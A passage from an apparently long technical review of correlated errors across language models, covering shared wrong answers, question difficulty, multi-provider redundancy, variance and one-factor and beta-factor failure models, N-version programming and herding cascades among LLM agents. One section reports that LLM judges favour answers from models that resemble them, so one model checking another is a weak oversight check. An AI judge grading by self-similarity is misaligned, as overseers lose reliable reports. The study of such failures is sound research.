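*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of different models. It covers the recorded answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. It also covers 20 models' ratings of 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

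Two accurate models often agree because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. On HELM, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

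Some pairs of models made nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Buying models from two companies therefore doesn't guarantee that they will make different errors.

A regression on the model pairs linked higher agreement to a shared company, a shared base architecture and higher accuracy. The importance of each depends on the dataset. On HELM, two models from different companies, each with accuracy one standard deviation above average, have a predicted agreement of about 74%, compared with 60% for an average pair. A shared company adds only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, the same rise in accuracy adds about 5 points, a shared company adds 7 and a shared architecture adds 8.

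Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

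A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree completely. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right 81% of the time and share a wrong answer about 0.3% of the time, for a total of 81.3%. If they agree on 90% of questions, CAPA is (0.900 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so it also accounts for the models' confidence.

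Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group from other developers. Similarity, as measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. It rose more steeply among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that later stages of training may contribute to the similarity.

A newer approach tries to predict joint failures from ordinary writing. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 responses to each. They then compressed the responses, first singly and then in pairs. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between x and y is:

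distance = (C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / larger of C(x) and C(y)

Texts that share many patterns compress well together, so the distance between them is short. Part of that distance reflects only which characters the texts contain. Tieman and Markou therefore repeated the calculation with scrambled versions of each response and removed the part that the scrambled versions predicted. They call the remainder "inferred generative-process diversity", meaning likely differences in how the models produce text.

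More diverse pairs of models failed together less often on each of ten benchmarks, even after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average rank correlation between diversity and joint failure was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. Average excess joint failure fell from 0.167 among the least diverse pairs to 0.086 among the most diverse. The relationship is modest, accounting for about 5% of the remaining variation in rank. Tieman and Markou have not tested whether a group of models chosen for its diversity would fail less.

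### The difficulty objection

Some questions are hard for any model, so even two models with nothing in common would tend to fail on them together. The results above might therefore reflect the difficulty of the questions more than the similarity of the models.

CAPA is open to this objection because its chance level assumes that each model's errors fall evenly across the questions, so the variance term in the Eckhardt and Lee formula counts as similarity. Suppose two models always get the easy half of a test right. On the hard half, each is right half the time and otherwise picks one of three wrong options at random. Their answers to any given question are independent, yet their CAPA is 0.20.

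Uneven question difficulty affects Kim and colleagues' measure less, because a hard question raises it only if one wrong answer is more tempting than the others. They acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct. Tieman and Markou adjust for tempting answers, but they use each model's average error rate to calculate what to expect by chance, so uneven difficulty can still raise their figures.

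Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty explains why similarity between models rises with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, and they conclude that difficulty isn't a significant reason for the rise. This doesn't establish how much of the overall similarity comes from difficulty.

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, makes the most direct attempt to find out, using results from 395 models on 27,842 questions. He fitted a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the ability of the test-taker and two properties of the question:

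P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty)))

In the formula, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. *Residual correlation* is the correlation between two models' errors that remains after removing a stated shared factor, in this case the pattern the formula predicts. The median CAPA in the data was 0.498, and the median residual correlation was −0.018. Zinner concludes that most of the joint failure is consistent with shared difficulty.

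The two numbers are on different scales, so the drop does not show what share of the agreement comes from difficulty. Only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs shared enough questions to compare, and some pairs could be very alike even though the median is near zero. Zinner published the study on his own website with a bot as co-author, and the public files are not enough to reproduce every analysis from the raw results. His follow-up with ten models and 1,500 new questions found some remaining dependence between model families, at 0.068 with an interval from 0.039 to 0.093.

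The formula estimates difficulty from the models' own results, so it can't separate questions that are hard in themselves from questions that every model in the sample gets wrong for some other shared reason. If every model learned the same false claim in training, the adjustment would attribute their joint failure to the question. The Colombian questions about the missing resolution would count as extremely difficult, though a lawyer with the document might answer them easily.

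Even if the objection is entirely right, it doesn't make a deployment safer. Suppose a thousand instances always fail on the same tenth of cases. If each instance handles a different random case, about 100 fail, with a standard deviation of 9.5. If they all handle the same random case, a hard case is a shared cause of failure, so all thousand fail together one time in ten and the standard deviation is 300. Instances can easily meet the same case together, for example when a tax rule changes overnight or when they all read the same web page.

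A customer-service deployment in which every instance answers an unrelated question is much closer to the first situation, even if the instances share the same weights. An operator therefore needs to know both how alike the instances are and how often they will receive the same case.

The remedy depends on why a model fails on a case. If the cause is a flaw in its own training, a different model may succeed. If the case is hard for every available model, the operator has to supply better evidence or pass the case to a person.

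### Using several providers

An extension of the Eckhardt and Lee model covers programs written by different methods. If A and B are two methods, or two providers, Popov and Littlewood give the chance that both fail as:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ for A) × (mean of θ for B) + covariance of the two

The covariance can be negative, in which case the pair fails together less often than independent instances would. Suppose each of two providers' models always fails on a tenth of cases and never on the rest. The two fail together 10% of the time if those cases are the same for both, and never if they don't overlap. The benefit of adding a second provider therefore depends on how much its hard cases overlap with the first's.

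The findings on providers appear to conflict:

| Study | Models | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | 349 | Agreement on wrong answers | 7 points higher within a company |
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | 71 | Agreement on wrong answers | 2 points higher within a company |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 15 | Errors on the same questions | No clear difference within a model family |
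| Zinner | 127 | Clusters of joint failure and developer names | Match close to chance |
| Manrique and colleagues | 15 | Clusters of similar answers | Clusters follow accuracy, not provider |

Sample size explains part of the conflict. The 349 Hugging Face models form more than 60,000 pairs, enough to detect a small effect, while 15 models form only 105. A difference of 2 points could go unnoticed in the smaller studies.

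The Colombian clusters are also weaker evidence of shared errors than they seem. Manrique and colleagues grouped models by how often they chose the same option, including the correct one. Accurate models will cluster on this measure even if their errors are independent, because they usually choose the correct option.

The benefit of adding a second provider also depends on whether its model replaces a copy of the first model or a different model from the same company. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that errors correlated at 0.906 between two answers from one model and at 0.591 between answers from two different models. Whether the different models came from the same family made no clear difference. The studies are compatible if most of the gain comes from changing the model and little from changing the company.

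The gain can still be too small to beat a single good model. A majority vote of the fifteen models in the Colombian study was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to shared misconceptions, since the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

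Another reason is that the models differ in accuracy, so weak ones can outvote a strong one. The vote beat the average model, which scored about 75%. But if fifteen models of that accuracy had made independent errors, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time, so the correlation still lowered the vote's accuracy.

Fortuna and Bertalanič saw a similar pattern in 4,928 mixtures of two to five models. The typical mixture had 6.3% less error than the average for teams that each used only one of its models, but no mixture was significantly better than a team using only the most accurate model. An operator who wants the lowest average error should therefore probably choose the most accurate model first. An operator who is more worried about every instance failing at once may accept a slightly higher average error in exchange for less correlated errors.

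Hiring is an example of the second concern. Kim and colleagues simulated up to twenty firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. This shows how little variety a mixture of models can provide, although the 20% isn't an error rate, because some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

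Operators also use a second model to check the work of the first, and similar errors weaken that check. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

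Zinner predicted that giving models different sources would reduce joint failure more than substituting another model, but substitution reduced it more in both of his tests. Substitution changed other parts of the set-up along with the provider, so the result doesn't isolate the provider's effect. His tests of giving every model the same wrong evidence were inconclusive for current models. A severe conflict in the shared instructions had a much clearer effect, multiplying joint failures by 4.3 (interval 3.4 to 5.9). This was a deliberate stress test, so it doesn't indicate how often such conflicts occur in practice. Still, a second provider gives little protection if the operator sends both models the same bad instructions.

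## Calculating how often many instances fail at once

Planning for bad days requires knowing the average failure rate, how much the number of failures varies around its average, and how often all instances fail at once. The correlation between instances gives the amount of variation exactly but doesn't determine how often they all fail together.

### The variance floor

Suppose N agents each make an error with variance s², and the errors of any two agents have correlation r. The variance of their total error is the sum of N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of r·s². Dividing the total by N gives the average error, and divides the variance by N²:

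variance of the average = [N·s² + N(N − 1)·r·s²] / N² = (1 − r)s²/N + r·s²

The term (1 − r)s²/N shrinks as the number of agents, N, grows. The term r·s², called the *variance floor*, does not depend on N. If some pairs of agents are more correlated than others, the formula still works with the average correlation as r.

This applies to failures if each failure counts as 1 and each success as 0. The score of an agent with failure rate p then has variance p(1 − p), so the floor is r·p(1 − p). *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same floor. When instances of one model all receive the same case, this floor equals the variance of θ in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

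In a large population, even a tiny correlation between failures can greatly increase how much the number of failures varies. If a thousand instances each fail 1% of the time, a correlation of 0.01 between every pair raises the standard deviation of the number of failures from 3.1 to 10.4, because each instance is correlated with 999 others.

### The effective number of independent agents

The *effective number of independent agents* is the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much as the actual one. An average of n independent agents has variance s²/n. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for n gives:

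n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With r = 0.5 this becomes 2N/(N + 1), which is below 2 for every N. In general, the number approaches 1/r as N grows and never exceeds it.

| Correlation | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated errors were among nine language models from seven families. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The first five were equivalent to 1.96, and adding more similar judges would never raise the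 total above about 2.6. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from independent judges with the same error patterns.

Kohli also checked whether hard items explained the shortfall, using disagreement among the human annotators to measure difficulty. Difficulty accounted for 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with finer groups. Unlike Zinner's adjustment, this measure doesn't depend on the models' own results, but human disagreement may be a poor guide to what is hard for a model.

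Ignoring the correlation can also make an inconclusive comparison look conclusive. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.206 and were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Treating their votes as independent understated the variance of the average by a factor of 2.85. In one example, 1,000 votes gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96, but a test that allowed for the dependence gave 1.52.

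The effective number describes only the variance. If the thousand instances work in teams of ten, and one failure brings down the whole team, their average correlation is 9/999, or about 0.009, so their effective number is 100, the number of teams. A thousand instances with a rare shared fault can have the same correlation and effective number. But the shared fault can bring down all thousand at once, which the team failures will practically never do.

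### The one-factor model

Banks have a similar problem with loans, because a recession can push many borrowers into default together. *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value* (Vasicek, 2002) sets out a model for this that Vasicek first derived in 1987. In the model, a borrower defaults when its assets are worth less than its debts, and the assets of different borrowers tend to lose value together.

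For AI agents, the asset value becomes a hidden score. Agent i has the score:

Xᵢ = √ρ·Y + √(1 − ρ)·Zᵢ

Y is a factor shared by every agent, such as how easy the current case is or how well a common service is working. Zᵢ is noise specific to agent i. Y and all the Zᵢ are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The square roots keep the variance of each score at 1 and give any two scores a correlation of ρ, the *latent correlation*. An agent fails when its score falls below a threshold c, which is set to match the failure rate of a single agent. For a failure rate of 1%, c is −2.33.

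Once Y is known, the agents fail independently, each with probability:

p(Y) = Φ((c − √ρ·Y) / √(1 − ρ))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a bell-curve variable falls below z. The calculation has the same structure as Eckhardt and Lee's, with p(Y) in place of θ(x). Eckhardt and Lee let the failure probability vary from case to case in any way at all, while Vasicek's model fixes the whole pattern with two numbers, p and ρ. In a very large population, the proportion that fails is simply p(Y). With a failure rate of 1% and a latent correlation of 0.3, it is:

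| Shared factor Y | Proportion of agents failing | Chance of a factor this low or lower |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.03% | 84% |
| 0 | 0.27% | 50% |
| −1 | 1.7% | 16% |
| −2 | 7.1% | 2.3% |
| −3 | 21% | 0.13% |

More than a tenth of the population fails when p(Y) exceeds 0.1. Since Φ(−1.28) = 0.1, the threshold is where (−2.33 − 0.548Y)/0.837 = −1.28, which gives Y = −2.29. The factor falls below that in about 1.1% of cases. If the agents were independent, a tenth of a large population would almost never fail together.

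An operator who runs a thousand instances and can handle 29 failures would be overwhelmed in about 9% of cases. If failures were independent, this would happen in one in five million cases. On a typical day, the operator would see fewer failures than average, because only about three instances in a thousand fail when Y is 0.

The standard deviation of outcomes is also a poor guide to the extremes. In Vasicek's example of a large loan portfolio with a 1% default rate and a latent correlation of 0.4, the proportion of loans in default has a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would exceed about 10% one time in a thousand, but the model's distribution exceeds 31% that often.

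In a small pool, the randomness of individual agents also matters. *Credit models and the crisis* (2009) gives the exact method: calculate the distribution of failures for each value of the shared factor, then average over those values. For equal loans, Vasicek approximates the result by replacing ρ with ρ + (1 − ρ)/N in the large-population formula. This raises a latent correlation of 0.3 to 0.37 for ten agents but barely changes it for a thousand.

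The derivation assumes that every loan has the same default rate and every pair of loans has the same latent correlation. Vasicek reports that the result still fitted the tail reasonably well in simulations of a real bank's 479 loans, which varied greatly in size and depended on fourteen shared factors.

### Latent correlation and observed correlation

An evaluator can't observe the hidden scores, only whether each answer was right or wrong. Scoring the answers as 0s and 1s and correlating them gives a different value from the latent correlation. In the example with a 1% failure rate and a latent correlation of 0.3, the 0s and 1s have a correlation of only 0.046. This scoring discards how close each agent came to the threshold, so two agents whose hidden scores rise and fall together look almost unrelated if both nearly always succeed.

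The right input to the one-factor model is the *tetrachoric correlation*, the latent correlation that would reproduce two agents' individual failure rates and the rate at which they fail together. Entering 0.046 instead of 0.3 cuts the calculated chance that more than a tenth of the population fails from 1.1% to less than one in three million.

The effective number of independent agents for failures should be calculated from the correlation between the 0s and 1s that record whether each instance failed. For the thousand instances, this gives 21. Using the latent correlation here would be the opposite mistake, and would give 3.3.

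### Why pairs are not enough

Even perfect knowledge of every pair doesn't determine how often a whole group fails. The *all-fail rate* is the share of cases on which every agent in the group fails. Suppose agents A and B each fail half the time, independently, so the four combinations in the table are equally likely. Agent C can follow either of two rules:

| A | B | C fails only if A and B differ | C fails only if A and B match |
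|---|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | works | fails |
| fails | works | fails | works |
| works | fails | fails | works |
| works | works | works | fails |

Suppose A and B each fail half the time, independently of each other. If C fails exactly when A and B differ, the three never fail together. If C fails exactly when they match, all three fail together 1/4 of the time. Under both rules C fails half the time, and knowing the outcome of only A or only B gives no information about C, so every pair is independent. If C ignores A and B and fails at random half the time, all three fail together 1/8 of the time.

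All three groups have the same failure rates, zero correlations and an effective number of 3. Yet a majority vote fails 75% of the time under the "differ" rule, 25% under the "match" rule and 50% if C fails at random.

Language models probably don't behave like either rule, but realistic numbers also allow a wide range of joint failure rates. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) considers a task with a 5.5% failure rate and a correlation of 0.12 between repeated attempts. If the correlation comes from occasions when all attempts have the same outcome, a majority vote over very many attempts fails 0.7% of the time. Other patterns with the same failure rate and correlation can raise that to 3.1%. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) shows the same problem for machine components, where models that give the same predictions for every pair can give different predictions for larger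 groups.

### Sixty-seven models on the same questions

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared predicted and observed all-fail rates for 67 models from 21 providers. The main test used MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems that are not multiple-choice. All 67 models failed the same 17 of the 330 problems they all attempted, an all-fail rate of 0.052 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.081).

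Chen then fitted three models of dependence to how pairs of language models failed:

| Model of dependence | All-fail rate | Problems out of 330 |
|---|---|---|
| One-factor, latent correlation 0.78 | 0.021 | 7 |
| Bell-curve scores, with a separate correlation for each pair | 0.023 | 8 |
| Clayton, with stronger clustering of extreme failures | 0.026 | 9 |
| Observed | 0.052 | 17 |

The observed all-fail rate is about 2.5 times the one-factor prediction, with a 90% interval from 1.7 to 3.4. There is no gap for two models, because the fit guarantees a match, but in random subsets the gap widens steadily as models are added. A latent correlation of 0.78 fits the pairs, while matching the all-fail rate of the full pool would take 0.89, so no single value fits both.

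An earlier version of Chen's analysis correlated the 0s and 1s directly. That correlation was 0.53, which gives a predicted rate of 0.0016 and makes the gap look like a factor of 32. Chen now attributes most of that factor to using the wrong type of correlation.

The remaining gap is about ten problems, so a few errors in the answer key or the automatic marking could account for much of it. If the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked as failing. In a separate test on programming problems, Chen guarded against this by keeping only problems whose reference solution passed the grader. All 18 models failed five of the remaining 63 problems, about three times the one-factor prediction (interval 1.5 to 6.2). Faulty marking is less likely to explain this result, but it rests on only five problems.

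The question format also affects how often all the models fail together. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice questions. When Chen removed the options and asked 18 models for free answers, all 18 failed on 10 of 79 questions. With four options and 52 models, at least one model will often guess right, so a multiple-choice test can hide questions that no model can answer without guessing. The number of models also contributes to the difference, because 18 models are more likely to all fail than 52. The free-answer result also depends on the marking, which was done by five language models. If an answer counts as correct when any one of them accepted it, the number of questions that all 18 models failed falls from ten to three.

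Chen left out dedicated reasoning models, and the best of the 67 models scored only 83.6% on MATH-500. The 0.052 rate at which all 67 are wrong may therefore be too high for current models with reasoning switched on. For this pool, though, no vote or routing system that picks one of the 67 answers can be right more than 94.8% of the time.

### A separate chance of total failure

Chen's explanation for the gap is that some questions defeat every model. The one-factor model has no room for such questions. However bad the shared factor gets, each agent keeps some chance of succeeding, so the all-fail rate falls towards zero as agents join. A separate probability of total failure, π, prevents that:

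all-fail rate = π + (1 − π)·aᴺ

Here *a* is an agent's failure rate on all other occasions, when agents fail independently. The rate of simultaneous failure cannot drop below π, however many agents the operator adds.

Reliability engineers have long used the *beta-factor model*, which splits a component's failures into independent ones and common-cause ones that make the whole group fail. The beta factor is the share of the component's failures that are common-cause. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, the model remains the default in standards such as IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, and typical beta factors are 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment.

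Suppose each agent fails in 1% of cases and the beta factor is 10%. A shared cause then makes every agent fail in 0.1% of cases. Adding a second agent lowers the chance that all agents fail from 1% to about 0.11%, a third lowers it to about 0.10%, and further agents make almost no difference. If three agents failed independently, all three would fail in only 0.0001% of cases.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the model to three language-model agents that vote on an answer. The agents fail at different rates, and a cause that makes all three fail can't occur more often than the strongest one fails, so the paper calculates the shared part from the strongest agent's rate. The vote-counting step can also fail, and adding agents doesn't reduce that chance.

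If every correlated failure is total, the beta factor follows from the correlation r of the 0s and 1s:

beta factor = r / (1 − p + r·p)

The beta factor is almost the same as the correlation r when failures are rare, and a little higher when they are common. For example, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) converts a correlation of 0.44 between AI reviewers that each miss 10% of faults into a beta factor of about 0.46.

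The one-factor and beta-factor models can agree on every pair of agents and still give very different pictures of a bad day. Both correlated models below have a 1% failure rate, a correlation of 0.046 between failures and a standard deviation of about 22:

| Model of a thousand instances | 30 or more fail | More than 100 fail | All 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | about 1 in 5 million | effectively zero | effectively zero |
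| One-factor | 9% | 1.1% | effectively zero |
| Beta-factor | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

An operator would prepare for far more trouble under the one-factor model when deciding how many people to keep on call, but would worry more under the beta-factor model when deciding whether to keep a manual backup for the entire service.

Kohli's nine judges provide a small test. The calculations below treat the judges as interchangeable, each wrong on 32.5% of items, with a correlation of 0.391 between their errors:

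| Method | Items that all nine judges get wrong, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Nine independent judges | fewer than 1 |
| 2.18 independent judges | 86 |
| One-factor | about 50 |
| Beta-factor | about 158 |
| Observed | 51 |

The one-factor model is nearly exact here, although it missed more than half of the total failures among Chen's 67 models. That fits Chen's finding that the gap is small in small groups. The beta-factor model predicts three times too many total failures because it assumes that a shared error always affects all nine judges. Using the effective number in the formula for independent judges doesn't work either, because that number was only meant to match a variance.

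### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) provides the classic evidence that separately built systems fail together. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version passed 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million more.

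The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, while the experiment's test statistic implies about 126 if failures were independent. Programs from both universities shared these failures, so a common teacher or classroom can't be the whole explanation.

Some programmers made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Because of this, one program failed 231 tests and another failed 37, all of which the first also failed. Knight and Leveson had already corrected the specification after an earlier experiment and don't think the specification caused these faults.

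Their counts also show how a beta factor can mislead. About a fifth of the individual failures coincided with another program's failure. An analyst who used that fifth as the beta factor would expect all 27 programs to fail together about 140 times in a million tests, but the most that failed together was eight, which happened on two tests.

The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this application and did not reject the method of running several versions.

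In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification. They accepted 48 programs written in Pascal, Python or Rust. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

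Majority voting still cut the average number of failures by about two-thirds. In the million tests, a single program failed 387 times on average and a group of three failed 131 times, while 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. If the programs had been independent, the average group of three would have failed less than once, which is hundreds of times less often. Whether correlated redundancy is worth having therefore depends on whether it is compared with a single program or with the independence calculation.

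### Data requirements and weak points

All of these methods need records that show what every agent did on the same case or at the same time.

| Method | What to measure | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number | Average correlation between failures | Gives the variance but not the chance of extreme outcomes |
| One-factor model | Failure rate, and how often pairs fail together | Can underestimate total failure in large groups |
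| Beta-factor model | Failure rate, and the share of failures that take out the whole group | Treats partial failures as total |
| Alpha-factor model | How often exactly one, two, three or more agents fail | Needs many joint failures from a group of the same size |
| Direct all-fail rate | Cases on which every agent fails | Needs a huge number of cases if total failure is rare |

The alpha-factor model extends the beta-factor model to allow for partial failures. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) defines each alpha factor as the share of failure events that involve exactly a given number of components. In Knight and Leveson's data, 92.4% of the tests with any failure involved one program, 3.3% involved two, 2.1% involved three and 2.2% involved four or more. They could calculate these shares because they had a million tests.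 The 2013 paper notes that engineers in most industries know a lot about how often a component fails and very little about common-cause failures.

When such data are missing, engineers may use judgement instead. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) sets beta factors for software in nuclear plants by scoring qualities that could make components fail together, with weights that reliability engineers chose. An operator of AI instances could score shared model weights, prompts and providers in the same way, but the resulting beta factor would be an informed guess.

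Running ten thousand instances on one case measures that case's failure probability very precisely but samples only one value of the shared factor, so estimating how often many instances fail at once requires observing more cases. In the one-factor example, about 270 cases are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one in which more than a tenth of the population fails. In the matching beta-factor example, about 6,400 cases are needed for the same chance of seeing at least one total failure.

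Measuring the all-fail rate directly requires no assumptions about its cause, as long as the test cases resemble those in the deployment. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, an operator needs about 3,000 test cases in which the instances never all fail together. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. Butler and Finelli describe the same limit on testing for independence in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that where failures must be extraordinarily rare, no practical experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace an experiment.

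## Herding when instances see one another's choices

Instances that never interact can fail together only through a common cause. Once they can see one another's choices, they can also fail together because a few early instances happened to choose badly. For example, an agent that picks a software package by its download count partly relies on the choices of those who downloaded it before.

Two papers from 1992 explain how herding can happen even if everyone reasons correctly: Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Bikhchandani and colleagues define an *information cascade* as a situation in which each person's best option is to copy those who went before, whatever their own information suggests.

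### How a sequence settles on the wrong choice

Romano, in *Informational cascades in financial economics*, describes the simplest version of the model. A project is equally likely to be good or bad, and agents decide in turn whether to invest. Each agent has a private signal about the project, such as a document nobody else has read. The signals are independent of one another and right with the same probability, here 70%. Agents can see what their predecessors chose but not their signals. Suppose the project is good:

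1. The first agent has only its own signal, so it invests 70% of the time.
2. The second agent can infer the first agent's signal from its choice. If its own signal agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the two signals cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. If the first two agents made the same choice, the third copies them even if its own signal disagrees.

The third agent invests even if its own signal is bad. The first investment multiplies the odds that the project is good by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The second is weaker evidence, because it may have come from a coin toss, and multiplies them by 0.85/0.65, or 1.31. Together they make the odds about 3 to 1. A bad signal cuts the odds to 1.31 to 1, which still favours investing. Since the third agent would invest whatever its signal, its choice gives the fourth no new evidence. The fourth agent and everyone after it are therefore in the same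 position as the third.

| First two agents | Probability if the project is good | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both invest | 0.7 × 0.85 = 59.5% | Everyone invests |
| Both decline | 0.3 × 0.65 = 19.5% | Everyone declines |
| One invests, one declines | 21% | The next two agents start afresh |

The sequence therefore settles on the wrong choice about 25% of the time (19.5/(19.5 + 59.5)). The chance that no cascade has started after ten agents is only 0.04%. If tied agents follow their own signals instead of tossing a coin, the error rate falls to about 16%.

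A majority vote of 101 agents who each used only their own signal would be wrong about once in 77,000 votes. Agents in a cascade receive just as much information, but almost none of it affects their choices, because after the first few agents nobody's choice reflects their own signal.

Copying still makes sense for each agent, because an agent late in the sequence is right about 75% of the time, compared with 70% on its own signal. An evaluator who tracked average accuracy would therefore see an improvement when agents started to see one another's choices. But if a thousand agents chose independently, about 300 would be wrong, give or take about 15. With copying, nearly all thousand are wrong in a quarter of the sequences.

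Cascades are also fragile. A thousand identical choices are no stronger evidence than the first two, so the odds that the shared choice is right are still only about 3 to 1. If someone publishes one contrary report from a source that is right 70% of the time, agents whose own signals agree with it will stop copying. Bikhchandani and colleagues use cascades to explain why people in one place behave alike and why mass behaviour can change easily.

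Hiding the early choices makes errors much less common. If the first eleven agents chose without seeing one another's choices and everyone else followed their majority, the population would be wrong about 8% of the time instead of 25%. But those eleven agents couldn't learn from one another.

The model applies to AI instances only if they have different information. If identical instances read the same document, they have much the same signal, and copying adds little to the errors they already share. Instances that read different documents or serve different users fit the model better. The model also assumes that agents give one another's choices exactly the weight they deserve. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models do this.

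### Thirteen models and 48 songs

The largest such experiment follows the design of Music Lab, a 2006 study in which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let people download unfamiliar songs from parallel online markets. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people with 168,480 language-model agents.

Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite genres of music. It read 48 song titles and picked four, then read the lyrics of those four and decided which to recommend. The researchers generated new songs for the experiment, so that the models were unlikely to have met them in training. For each of 13 models, they ran 17 separate populations, or "worlds":

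| Condition | Worlds per model | Agents per world | What each agent saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with recommendation counts |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | Titles with recommendation counts, most recommended first |

All counts started at zero, and each recommendation raised the recommended song's count before the next agent's turn. The agents did not exchange messages, so these counts and the order of the titles were all they knew about one another.

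Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each influenced world departed from the independent one. If a song's share of recommendations is p under influence and q in the independent world, the divergence is:

divergence = sum over all songs of p × log(p/q)

A divergence of zero means the shares are identical. If independent agents spread their recommendations evenly over all 48 songs and influenced agents spread theirs evenly over only 12, the divergence is log 4, or about 1.4.

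Every model diverged significantly from its independent world under both kinds of influence. Under strong influence the average divergence was 1.19, about four times the figure for people in Music Lab. Under weak influence it was about nine times the human figure. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, diverged much less than the others. GPT-5 was close to the human figure under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much.

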